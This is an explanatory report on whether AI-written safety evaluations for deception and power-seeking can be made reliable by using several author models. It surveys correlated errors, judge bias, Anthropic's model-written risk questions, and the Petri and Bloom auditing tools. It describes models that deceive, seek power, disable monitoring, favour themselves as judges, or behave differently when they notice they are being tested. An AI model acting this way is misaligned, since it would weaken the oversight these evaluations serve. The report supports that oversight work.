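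The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs. They used human-written solutions to get the correct outputs. They had already removed problems that nearly all or hardly any programs solved, so their results describe problems of medium difficulty for these models.

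Voting can raise reliability a little because the programs were already good, or because they fail together. To separate the two, Nogueira and colleagues divide the gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have produced:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

R_single is the average reliability of the group's members, where a program counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote. R_independent is the reliability the vote would have if each program failed the same number of tests but its failures fell on tests at random. Effectiveness is 1 when R_vote equals R_independent and 0 when voting is no improvement on R_single.

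Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests. None of them passes every test, so R_single is 0. If the failures are independent, at least two of the three pass a given test with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The vote passes all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. If, across many such groups, the vote passed every test in 30% of them, the effectiveness would be 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4.

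The real figures were close to that. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. The effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. If the programs had failed independently, the reliability of the larger groups would have risen to roughly 0.95.

Nogueira and colleagues also compared the programs in pairs. On ordinary tests, 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on edge cases 72% did. This does not necessarily mean that the models reason alike, because the calculation treats all tests of one kind as equally hard, ignoring the differences in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

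### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

The researchers varied the model, the language and the prompt separately, so they could measure which kind of variety helps voting most. They compared groups of programs that all used the same model with mixed groups that used at least two, and did the same for language and prompt.

| What the group shares or mixes | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
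|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Groups whose programs all came from one model achieved about 25% of the possible gain, and mixing models raised that to 44%. Each of the 12 models did better in groups of three with other models' programs than with more of its own. Mixing languages helped less, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had concluded from the students' programs that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce shared failures.

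In this study, groups of three programs from one model had higher absolute reliability (0.92) than mixed groups of three (0.90). This is because the strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups. The effectiveness measure accounts for such differences in quality.

The benefit of mixing depends heavily on which models are used. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Voting among five programs from two weak models, Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, made reliability slightly worse. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 had the most strongly correlated failures of any two models, even though they come from different developers. The figure of 0.44 includes groups that combine models from the same developer, so groups that mix model families might do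 somewhat better.

No pair of models was more reliable than the best model alone. The best pair, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions, where a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843 and the best single model scored 0.905. In the launch experiment, all 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests ran without failure, so adding programs from other systems could not have improved reliability.

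Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out what had gone wrong. In one problem, a program had to work out from the layout of a grid which values were connected. Thirty-four partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were. This is the reverse of Bishop's finding that unrelated mistakes can produce the same failures. Like these programs, two evaluations that disagree about some models may rest on the same wrong assumption.

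### Choosing models to write evaluations

A developer who wants three AI-written deception tests would do better to ask three different models, preferably from different developers, than to ask one model three times. The results for prompts suggest that repeated requests to one model would add little, even with instructions to be original. However, mixed groups in Nogueira's study still achieved less than half of the possible gain.

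It also makes sense to keep the models from seeing one another's work. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that models that write tests after seeing faulty code tend to build the same faults into the tests, which catch fewer errors than tests written independently. A model that reads one deception test before writing a second might similarly copy the first test's definition of deception.

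The size of the benefit for evaluations is unknown. Contest problems have precise specifications and one correct behaviour, and Nogueira and colleagues think this makes them a best case for independent failures. A brief to test for deception leaves far more for the author to decide. This could make the evaluations more varied, but it could also give authors more room to make the same assumptions. Neither experiment can show which effect is stronger, because both used specifications that fixed what the programs should do.

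Both studies also had correct answers to compare the programs with. Before any voting, the researchers in one study used these answers to discard four of the 69 attempts, and those in the other discarded the 41% of programs that failed a basic test. They then used the same answers to identify which programs had failed, which model was best and which models complemented each other. A developer with three deception tests has no such answers about which models are deceptive, so they can't calculate how effective the tests are as a group or know whether to trust one author over the other two.

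A developer who accepts that a model is honest because three evaluations agree is treating agreement as proof of correctness. Engineers did the same when they tested programs by comparing two of them. Knight and Leveson point out that this comparison can miss any error common to both programs.

Disagreements are more useful, but they may be hard to resolve. Anyone who knows some geometry can settle whether three points fit inside a circle, but not the dispute about angles, because the specification allowed both answers and the reference program happened to use one of them. Disagreements between deception tests will often be like the dispute about angles. If one author counts a misleading but true statement as deception and another does not, somebody has to decide what the developer meant to measure.

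## How often models from different developers make the same mistake

The coding experiments covered a few dozen models and problems with one correct solution. Multiple-choice leaderboards have far more data, with answers from hundreds of models to the same thousands of questions. Researchers can use this data to calculate how often two models both get a question wrong and how often they choose the same wrong answer. Writing an evaluation involves much more than answering questions, but when an AI author writes the answer key, its mistakes end up in the key. A second author can expose only the mistakes it doesn't share. The mistakes considered here are honest ones, not the result of a shared disposition to sabotage evaluations.

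### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. HELM, run at Stanford, supplied the answers of 71 models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to 14,042 questions with four options. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

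On HELM, when both models in a pair answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. The agreement rate was higher than random for every pair on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of people who get a question wrong pick one option and 15% pick each of the other two. Two people who answer independently and both get it wrong will then pick the same option with probability 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 0.535, not far below the figure for HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

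In a regression on the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised the matching rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, where many developers keep their architectures secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points and accuracy mattered much more. For two models from different developers, the regression predicts a matching rate of about 52% if both are one standard deviation below average in accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation above. Someone who picks the best model from each of two companies is therefore likely to get a pair with unusually similar errors.

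Some similarities are hard to foresee. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Their third dataset came from a hiring task, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves and measured how far each model's ratings differed from theirs. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different developers, and sharing a developer had no clear effect. Part of this correlation comes from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

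Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of getting no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so shared mistakes may not explain all of the difference.

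### What a comparison of two models misses

The matching rate does not measure how often both models are wrong. Suppose two models write answer keys for the same 1,000 questions, and an expert checks every question on which the keys differ. Each model is wrong on 200 questions, or 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 20% × 20% = 4% of the questions, or 40. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those 40, the expert never sees 24 of the errors, or 2.4% of all questions.

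Now suppose that both models are wrong on the same 12% of the questions, and that their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as before. The comparison misses errors on 60% × 12% = 7.2% of the questions, or 72 questions. It still exposes 128 of the first model's 200 errors, but it misses three times as many as it would if the two models' errors were independent.

When evaluations can only pass or fail a model, any two that are wrong about it must agree, whereas two wrong answers to a four-option question can differ. If two deception tests are both wrong about the same 12% of models, comparing their verdicts won't reveal any of those errors.

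### A similarity score that allows for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two quantities in one score:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the proportion of questions on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. The term c_exp is the proportion expected if the models were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on four-option questions,

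c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3.

The score is 0 for models that agree as often as independent ones would, negative for models that agree less often than that, and 1 for models that always agree. Goel and colleagues normally calculate c_obs from the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so that a near tie between two options doesn't count as a firm choice.

For the two models in the example, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 0.653. If both are wrong on 4% of questions, they are both right on 64% and give the same wrong answer on 2.4%, so c_obs is 0.664 and κ is about 0.03. If both are wrong on 12%, they are both right on 72% and give the same wrong answer on 7.2%, so c_obs is 0.792 and κ is 0.40.

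Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They calculated each model's average similarity to models in its group from other developers, so that companies building on their own earlier models could not affect the result. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, one of academic questions and one of reasoning problems. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend. The rise with accuracy was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual model architecture, may not be enough to counter it.

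### Judges that share a model's mistakes

Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used each developer's most accurate model as a judge and graded all the other models against its answers. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves and underrated those that were more accurate.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives other models a point for each answer that matches its own. A weaker model is right on 60 of those 80. It gets the other 20 questions wrong, as the judge does, and gives the same wrong answer on 12 of them, so it scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model is right on 90 questions, including all of the judge's 80, and gives the judge's wrong answer on six of the other ten, so it scores 86 instead of 90. The true gap of 30 points shrinks to 14. In the HELM data, judges sometimes overrated models from their own developer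 by an especially large margin. An AI-written evaluation has the same weakness if its author also wrote the answer key.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

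The bias extended beyond models from the judge's own developer. Across all the models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because models similar to a good judge tend to be accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation for individual judges was still between 0.35 and 0.65. A developer can't remove this bias just by choosing a judge from another company.

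### Measurements on models from 2026

The models in those two studies are now old. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, were less accurate, at 66%, but their errors were also less correlated, at 0.20.

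Whether models came from the same developer again made little difference. Hossain and colleagues also tested three Gemini models and found an average correlation of 0.40 among them, compared with 0.42 among leading models from different companies. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was much lower, at 0.07.

As a second author, a small model would expose more of a leading model's errors than another leading model would, but it would also create far more work. Suppose a leading model judges 1,000 pairs and gets 80 wrong. The published correlations and error rates imply that a second leading model would disagree with it on about 65 pairs and expose 32 of the 80 errors. A small open-weight model would expose about 44 but disagree on nearly 350 pairs, mostly because it was wrong itself. Somebody would have to adjudicate some 280 more disagreements to find 12 more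 errors.

Models from the same developer can also differ between generations. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI models judged where an agent's work had gone wrong. Two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with GPT-5.5 or the older o3. Some of the disagreement was noise, since the older models often changed their answers when asked again.

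It is harder to tell whether models are growing more alike over time. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that a measure of excess agreement rose from 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. But the 2026 group contained more leading commercial models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of time from that of capability. The models' agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, which suggests that the models converged partly because they improved.

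### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Two models may fail on the same questions because the models are alike or because the questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same leaderboards with a statistical model that gives every question a difficulty and every AI model an ability. They measured the correlation between models that difficulty and ability did not explain. It was much weaker than the correlation in the earlier studies, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues.

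The new result depends on which models the researchers include. Jo and colleagues found almost no unexplained correlation when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but it appeared once they added models from other developers. If every model in a group has the same blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard until the group includes a model without it. Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the HELM models are nearly independent or so alike that the method fails. They also prove that any pattern of shared errors will look independent under a sufficiently flexible description of the questions.

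Hossain and colleagues made their own adjustment for difficulty, using the small models' results on each pair. The average correlation between leading models on RewardBench 2 hardly changed (0.465 before and 0.467 after). This is evidence against difficulty as the explanation for the correlation, although small models and leading models may find different pairs hard.

Models from different developers may make the same mistake because they were trained similarly or because some questions are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee showed that even authors who work separately tend to fail on the same cases if some cases are harder than others. A developer is exposed to the same shared errors whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. A differently trained model may catch a mistake that comes from similar training, while a question that is hard for all models may need a human specialist.

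Some of the shared errors may come from faulty benchmark questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions that all 37 models in a study got wrong, including one on which all 37 chose the same option, which can mean that the answer key is wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used the pattern of models' answers to flag suspicious items and found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

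A few wrong labels in an answer key can make accurate models appear to share mistakes. Suppose two judges choose between two responses, and each judge is truly wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other. If 3% of the labels are wrong, each judge appears to be wrong 7.7% of the time. Both appear to be wrong on 2.95% of items, mostly those with wrong labels, and the correlation between their apparent errors is 0.33. For two judges who are truly wrong 34% of the time, the same rate of wrong labels produces a correlation of only about 0.01.

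Wrong labels could therefore account for some of the rise in error correlation that all these studies report as models become more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed their result, but they describe this test for their small models, which make so many real errors that a few false ones have little effect. GPT-4o and Claude helped to produce some of the labels in RewardBench 2, which raises a further doubt.

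### Errors that a model repeats

A developer can catch some mistakes by asking one model the same question several times, so a second model is most useful for the mistakes that the first makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these errors become no rarer as models get larger, and that four mainstream error-detection methods work less well on them. It also found that adding evidence from a second model improved detection. This suggests that the second model doesn't share all of the first one's repeated errors, but it doesn't show how many they share.

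*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined repeated answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a small exploratory check, two of three Claude models shared these errors more often than chance would predict.

Wrong answers shared by a whole group of models can still be uncommon. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one of the six, the models' answer differed from the answer key only in units, because they gave an energy per mole and the key listed it per gram. In another, all four made the same mistake setting up the problem and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. A fifth model would have helped only if it had set up the problem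 differently.

### The effective number of authors

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much correlated opinions are worth. Suppose n authors each estimate the same quantity, their errors have variance σ², and the correlation between any two authors' errors is r. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent authors it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of authors:

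m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five authors whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 average out noise only as well as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent authors. Adding more authors raises this effective number toward a limit of 1/r, or 2 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs of models, the two models came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking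 the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number of judges to 1.94.

Human annotators were more independent of one another than the models were on the same task. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The comparison favours the humans, though, because their own majority defined the correct answers.

The effective number also depends on what is being estimated. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models were worth only about two votes when each answer was counted as right or wrong. The same models were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people when the study measured how much their departures from the full range of human answers varied.

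The formula describes the noise in an average, so we can't use it to calculate the chance that every author misses the same flaw. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. We would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent, and about 86 if the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges with the same average error rate. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

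Five deception tests could each miss 10% of deceptive models, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, and still fail in very different patterns. In pattern A, all five tests miss the same 5.5% of deceptive models, and their other misses never coincide. In pattern B, for 9.2% of deceptive models, exactly four tests miss the model and one catches it, with each test equally likely to be the one that does. The other misses again never coincide.

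| Pattern | Effective number of tests | All five miss | A majority misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one blind spot common to all | 1.7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| B: one test always catches the model | 1.7 | 0% | 9.2% |

A developer who investigates every alarm would catch every deceptive model under pattern B. One who takes a majority vote would do better under pattern A. To find out which pattern applies, the developer would need a set of models already known to be deceptive and a record of which tests missed each one.

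## Anthropic's AI-risk questions, written once by people and once by a model

Two models' answers to the same questions show how often they make the same mistake, but not how much their tests would differ if each wrote its own. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published a safety dataset that allows this kind of comparison with their 2022 paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. People and a language model separately wrote questions about the same traits. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could replace human question writers, but the dataset is also the earliest direct trial of redundant authorship for a safety evaluation, although the model that wrote the questions is long out of date.

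### How the model wrote its questions

The dataset tests models for 16 traits relevant to the risks of advanced AI, such as a desire for wealth, power or survival, willingness to cooperate with copies of themselves, and awareness of being an AI. Each item is a multiple-choice question that the model under test answers with a single letter. One question asks whether the model expects to ever be advanced enough to check its own code without people double-checking it. Replying that human input is crucial counts as harmless, and proposing to start today counts as power-seeking.

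For each trait, the researchers wrote a description and a handful of example questions. They gave these to a language model and asked it for similar questions, one at a time. In a separate step, a model labeled which answer displayed the trait. In the paper's general method, one model generates many candidates, another predicts the label of each, and only the candidates with confidently predicted labels are kept. This filter removes ambiguous questions, but not mistakes that both models make.

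Crowdworkers then checked samples from the paper's 154 model-written datasets. They rated the questions highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels, sometimes more often than for comparable human-written questions. Crowdworkers also wrote about a third of the 24,500 AI-risk questions, and the model wrote the rest.

### A gap of up to 63 points

In 2024, another group of researchers gave both sets to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If the sets measured the same traits equally well, each model should have shown each trait about as often on both. The rates differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

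The group repeated the measurements four times and found statistically significant differences between the two sets for 14 of the 16 traits. Repetition only rules out randomness in the models' answers as the cause, so it shows that the two sets give different results but not which set is wrong.

Reading the questions revealed many faults in the model-written set. Some answer options ended with a hint, such as a note that the option shows a desire for influence, or with an instruction to pick it. Others contained stray formatting tags. Some items had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. The group did not think the hints were deliberate and suspected that the model was repeating something from its training data.

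The answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were also inverted throughout, so the harmless answer counted as the dangerous one. This is hard to reconcile with the crowdworkers' high agreement, unless the inversion happened after they had checked the labels. It also casts doubt on the most striking result, Haiku's 88% for power-seeking. If that figure comes from the inverted key, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer 12% of the time, and the gap is 13 points in the opposite direction. However, correcting that one trait would lower Haiku's average gap only from 23 points to about 20.

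### Flaws, topics and style

An inverted key is a flaw in one set, and correcting it removes the part of the gap it caused. But two sound sets can also disagree because they ask about different things. The group converted every power-seeking question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a simple classifier using those numbers could tell 99% of the time whether a person or the model had written the question. The sets seemed to differ in formality, how closely they resembled real situations, and how much they dealt with subjects like politics and the economy. A model might turn down political office but accept control of a power grid, so two sets could give different results without either being wrong.

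Style can change a model's answers even when the content is the same. All of the human-written items and none of the model-written ones ended with "Answer:", which prompts a model to reply with a letter. Human-written questions had up to eight options, while model-written ones had two. A model choosing at random would show the trait half the time with two options, but only an eighth of the time with eight options if just one of them displayed it.

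To test whether a better model would close the gap, the group had a newer one write new questions from the original descriptions and examples. The difference fell to 2–3 points and the classifier's accuracy to 70%, but only after the researchers extracted the main topics of the human-written questions and told the model to write about them. Differences in topic therefore explain part of the original gap. The experiment can't show how much, because the newer model probably also made fewer mistakes.

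Giving the second author the first author's topics makes agreement less informative, because the second author is less likely to think of anything the first left out. Similarly, the group dropped the topic instructions for its final questions because it did not want to copy the gaps in the human-written set.

A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the model-written questions an average quality score of 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for the crowdworkers' questions and 7.5 for Anthropic's own example questions. The judge used a rubric that the group had written, but the scores are still a reason not to assume that the human author is right whenever the human and the model disagree.

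The researchers also tried a check that needs no second author. They told a model to answer each question in the most power-seeking way it could, then in the least power-seeking way. If the answer didn't change, the question could not reveal the trait. Many questions about self-awareness failed because the alternative answer was something like a fondness for spicy food, which no model would give even when told to.

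The human-written and model-written questions both ask models to describe their own inclinations. A model may say that it would refuse power and then take it when working as an agent. Comparing the two sets of questions can't reveal this weakness, because both have it.

### Tools that write whole evaluations

Newer tools place the model in a situation and observe what it does. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher gives an auditor model a short instruction, such as to pose as a hospital administrator and see whether the tested model disables a monitoring system. The auditor invents the details, plays the other characters and simulates the software. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Bloom, the tool by Gupta and colleagues that can write 100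 scenarios about a single behaviour, came out two months after Petri.

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom's judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and comparing their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true value of the higher correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

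This comparison tests the grader, but not whether the scenarios were good tests of the behaviour. To check the scenarios, Gupta and colleagues added hidden instructions to ordinary models, creating ten models with known quirks such as flattery or excessive emotional attachment. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from their unmodified versions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often.

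That is good evidence that Bloom can find a behaviour that matches the description it is given. But the researchers used the same description to create each quirk and to tell Bloom what to look for, so the test would not have revealed a badly chosen definition.

Anthropic gives no figure for how well Petri's judges agree with people, and advises users to calibrate the judges on a small set of transcripts they have read themselves. It used five models as auditors and the same five as judges. Each auditor ran all 111 instructions on every model under test, and each judge scored all the resulting transcripts, which gave 2,775 scores for each model tested.

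Some differences between auditors had little to do with what they treated as misalignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused its role with that of the model under test in about 10% of transcripts, and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. GPT-5 seemed better than the others at drawing misbehaviour out of Claude Sonnet models. But performance also depended on the auditors' instructions. With an earlier version of those instructions, o4-mini had drawn out much more misbehaviour than the other auditors, so Anthropic declined to name a best one.

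In Bloom, the choice of author affected the content of the questions as well as their political slant. Asked to test for political bias, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Even changing one evaluator model's reasoning effort could reorder the results. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much each favoured itself when it was meant to be a neutral judge. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples given to the evaluator, but 0.38 when they varied its reasoning effort. Sonnet 4.5 was still the least biased in nearly every version.

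Style still matters in these tools, because a model that notices an auditor's verbal habits may realise that it is being tested. Petri's auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real conversations with chatbots. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes efforts to make the scenarios more realistic. After these changes, the median drop in how often Claude models remarked on being tested was about 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The transcripts suggest that this was because the more realistic scenarios hid the temptation among routine material, and some models never noticed it. A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that these models had become more cautious.

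Petri is a limited form of redundant authorship because all the auditors work from instructions that people wrote. Anthropic found that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Five auditors can fill in the details of an instruction in five different ways, but any gap in the instructions affects all of them.

### Models that take their own tests

If a model writes a test that suits it, a developer who lets it evaluate itself or its close relatives will get flattering results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this with seven models that each wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding. Because some tests are harder than others, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group on the same test. They then compared this relative score with the one the model got on a human-written benchmark:

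self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on the human-written test.

Suppose a model scores 70% on the human-written test, where the average is also 70%, and 66% on its own harder test, where the average is 60%. Its relative score rises from 1.0 to 1.1, so its self-bias is 0.1. The average self-bias in the study was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding.

Most of this came from wrong answers in the key, because a model gets a point when it repeats a mistake it made while writing the key. When the researchers kept the human-written mathematics questions but replaced the key with the model's own answers, the relative score rose by 0.092. Having the model rephrase the questions raised it by only 0.021, and using the model's choice of topics raised it by 0.025.

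Combining questions from three models reduced the bias to 0.031, and using seven models reduced it to 0.008. Much of the reduction is dilution, since a model with a self-bias of 0.10 that writes a third of the questions has its advantage on only that third, which leaves about 0.033 overall. But the combined tests were also more accurate. In mathematics, after the researchers applied other corrections, combining authors raised the correlation with scores on the human-written benchmark from 0.84 to 0.92 without adding questions. Mistakes that all the authors share would remain.

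In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separated writing a test from judging it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, and all three translated every text into English. The model that wrote a text also judged its translations in one version of the experiment, while an unrelated scoring program judged them in the other. The researchers ranked the three translations of each text, then calculated each model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. A score of −0.5 means that a model placed half a rank higher on its own test.

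| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Wrote the texts and judged the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When each model both wrote the test and acted as judge, it ranked itself first. Judges are known to prefer models similar to themselves, and here that preference added to the advantage of having written the test. Using an outside judge would therefore remove only part of the bias.

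The effect depended heavily on the language. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the scores lay between −0.15 and 0.14, with no consistent sign of self-favouring. All three write varied English, but in the rarer languages each repeats itself in its own way. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara repeated phrases over and over, and models translated their own garbled texts better than their rivals did. Using only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias. Safety evaluations are mostly in English, so the bias is probably smaller in them than in these results.

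Several later studies found that models had little or no advantage on tests written by a model from their own family. *DevBench* (2026) had models from three families each write 684 programming tasks, and found that models did not do significantly better on their own family's tasks. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports the same for 560 questions from each of three authors, whose tests ranked the models almost identically (Kendall's W of 0.987). In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), none of four families got the highest score on its own test.

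Better checking may explain some of the difference from Yuan and colleagues' results. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six to eight models write nearly 17,000 questions, and discarded those that other models' answers or a separate judge showed to be ambiguous or wrongly keyed. The remaining family effects were modest and went in both directions. Discarding wrong keys removes the main source of self-bias that Yuan and colleagues identified. Zheng and colleagues also found that models' skill at answering questions correlated only moderately with their skill at writing them (0.37), so the highest-scoring model is not necessarily the best author.

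An average near zero can hide large effects on individual models. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), models on average scored 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family. But GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on such tasks and 46.4 on the others, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did 18.5 points worse on its own family's tasks. GLM-5.1 placed second, but without its family's tasks it would have been level with the third-placed model.

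A large gap doesn't always mean bias, either. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 0.951 and 0.882 at finding relevant information in data from two OpenAI models, but 0.564 in data from Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested no other model on these three datasets, so Claude's data may have been harder. Yuan and colleagues used a reference group to rule out this explanation.

Nearly all these experiments measure ability, where a model benefits from knowing the answers to its own questions. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) comes closest to a safety evaluation. It had models write questions meant to draw out prejudiced answers, and models gave such answers about equally often whether the questions came from their own family or another. Petri's results suggest more caution about judging, because GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than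 the other judges did. A developer can avoid both risks by letting a competitor write and judge the tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other in 2025.

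## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day in August.

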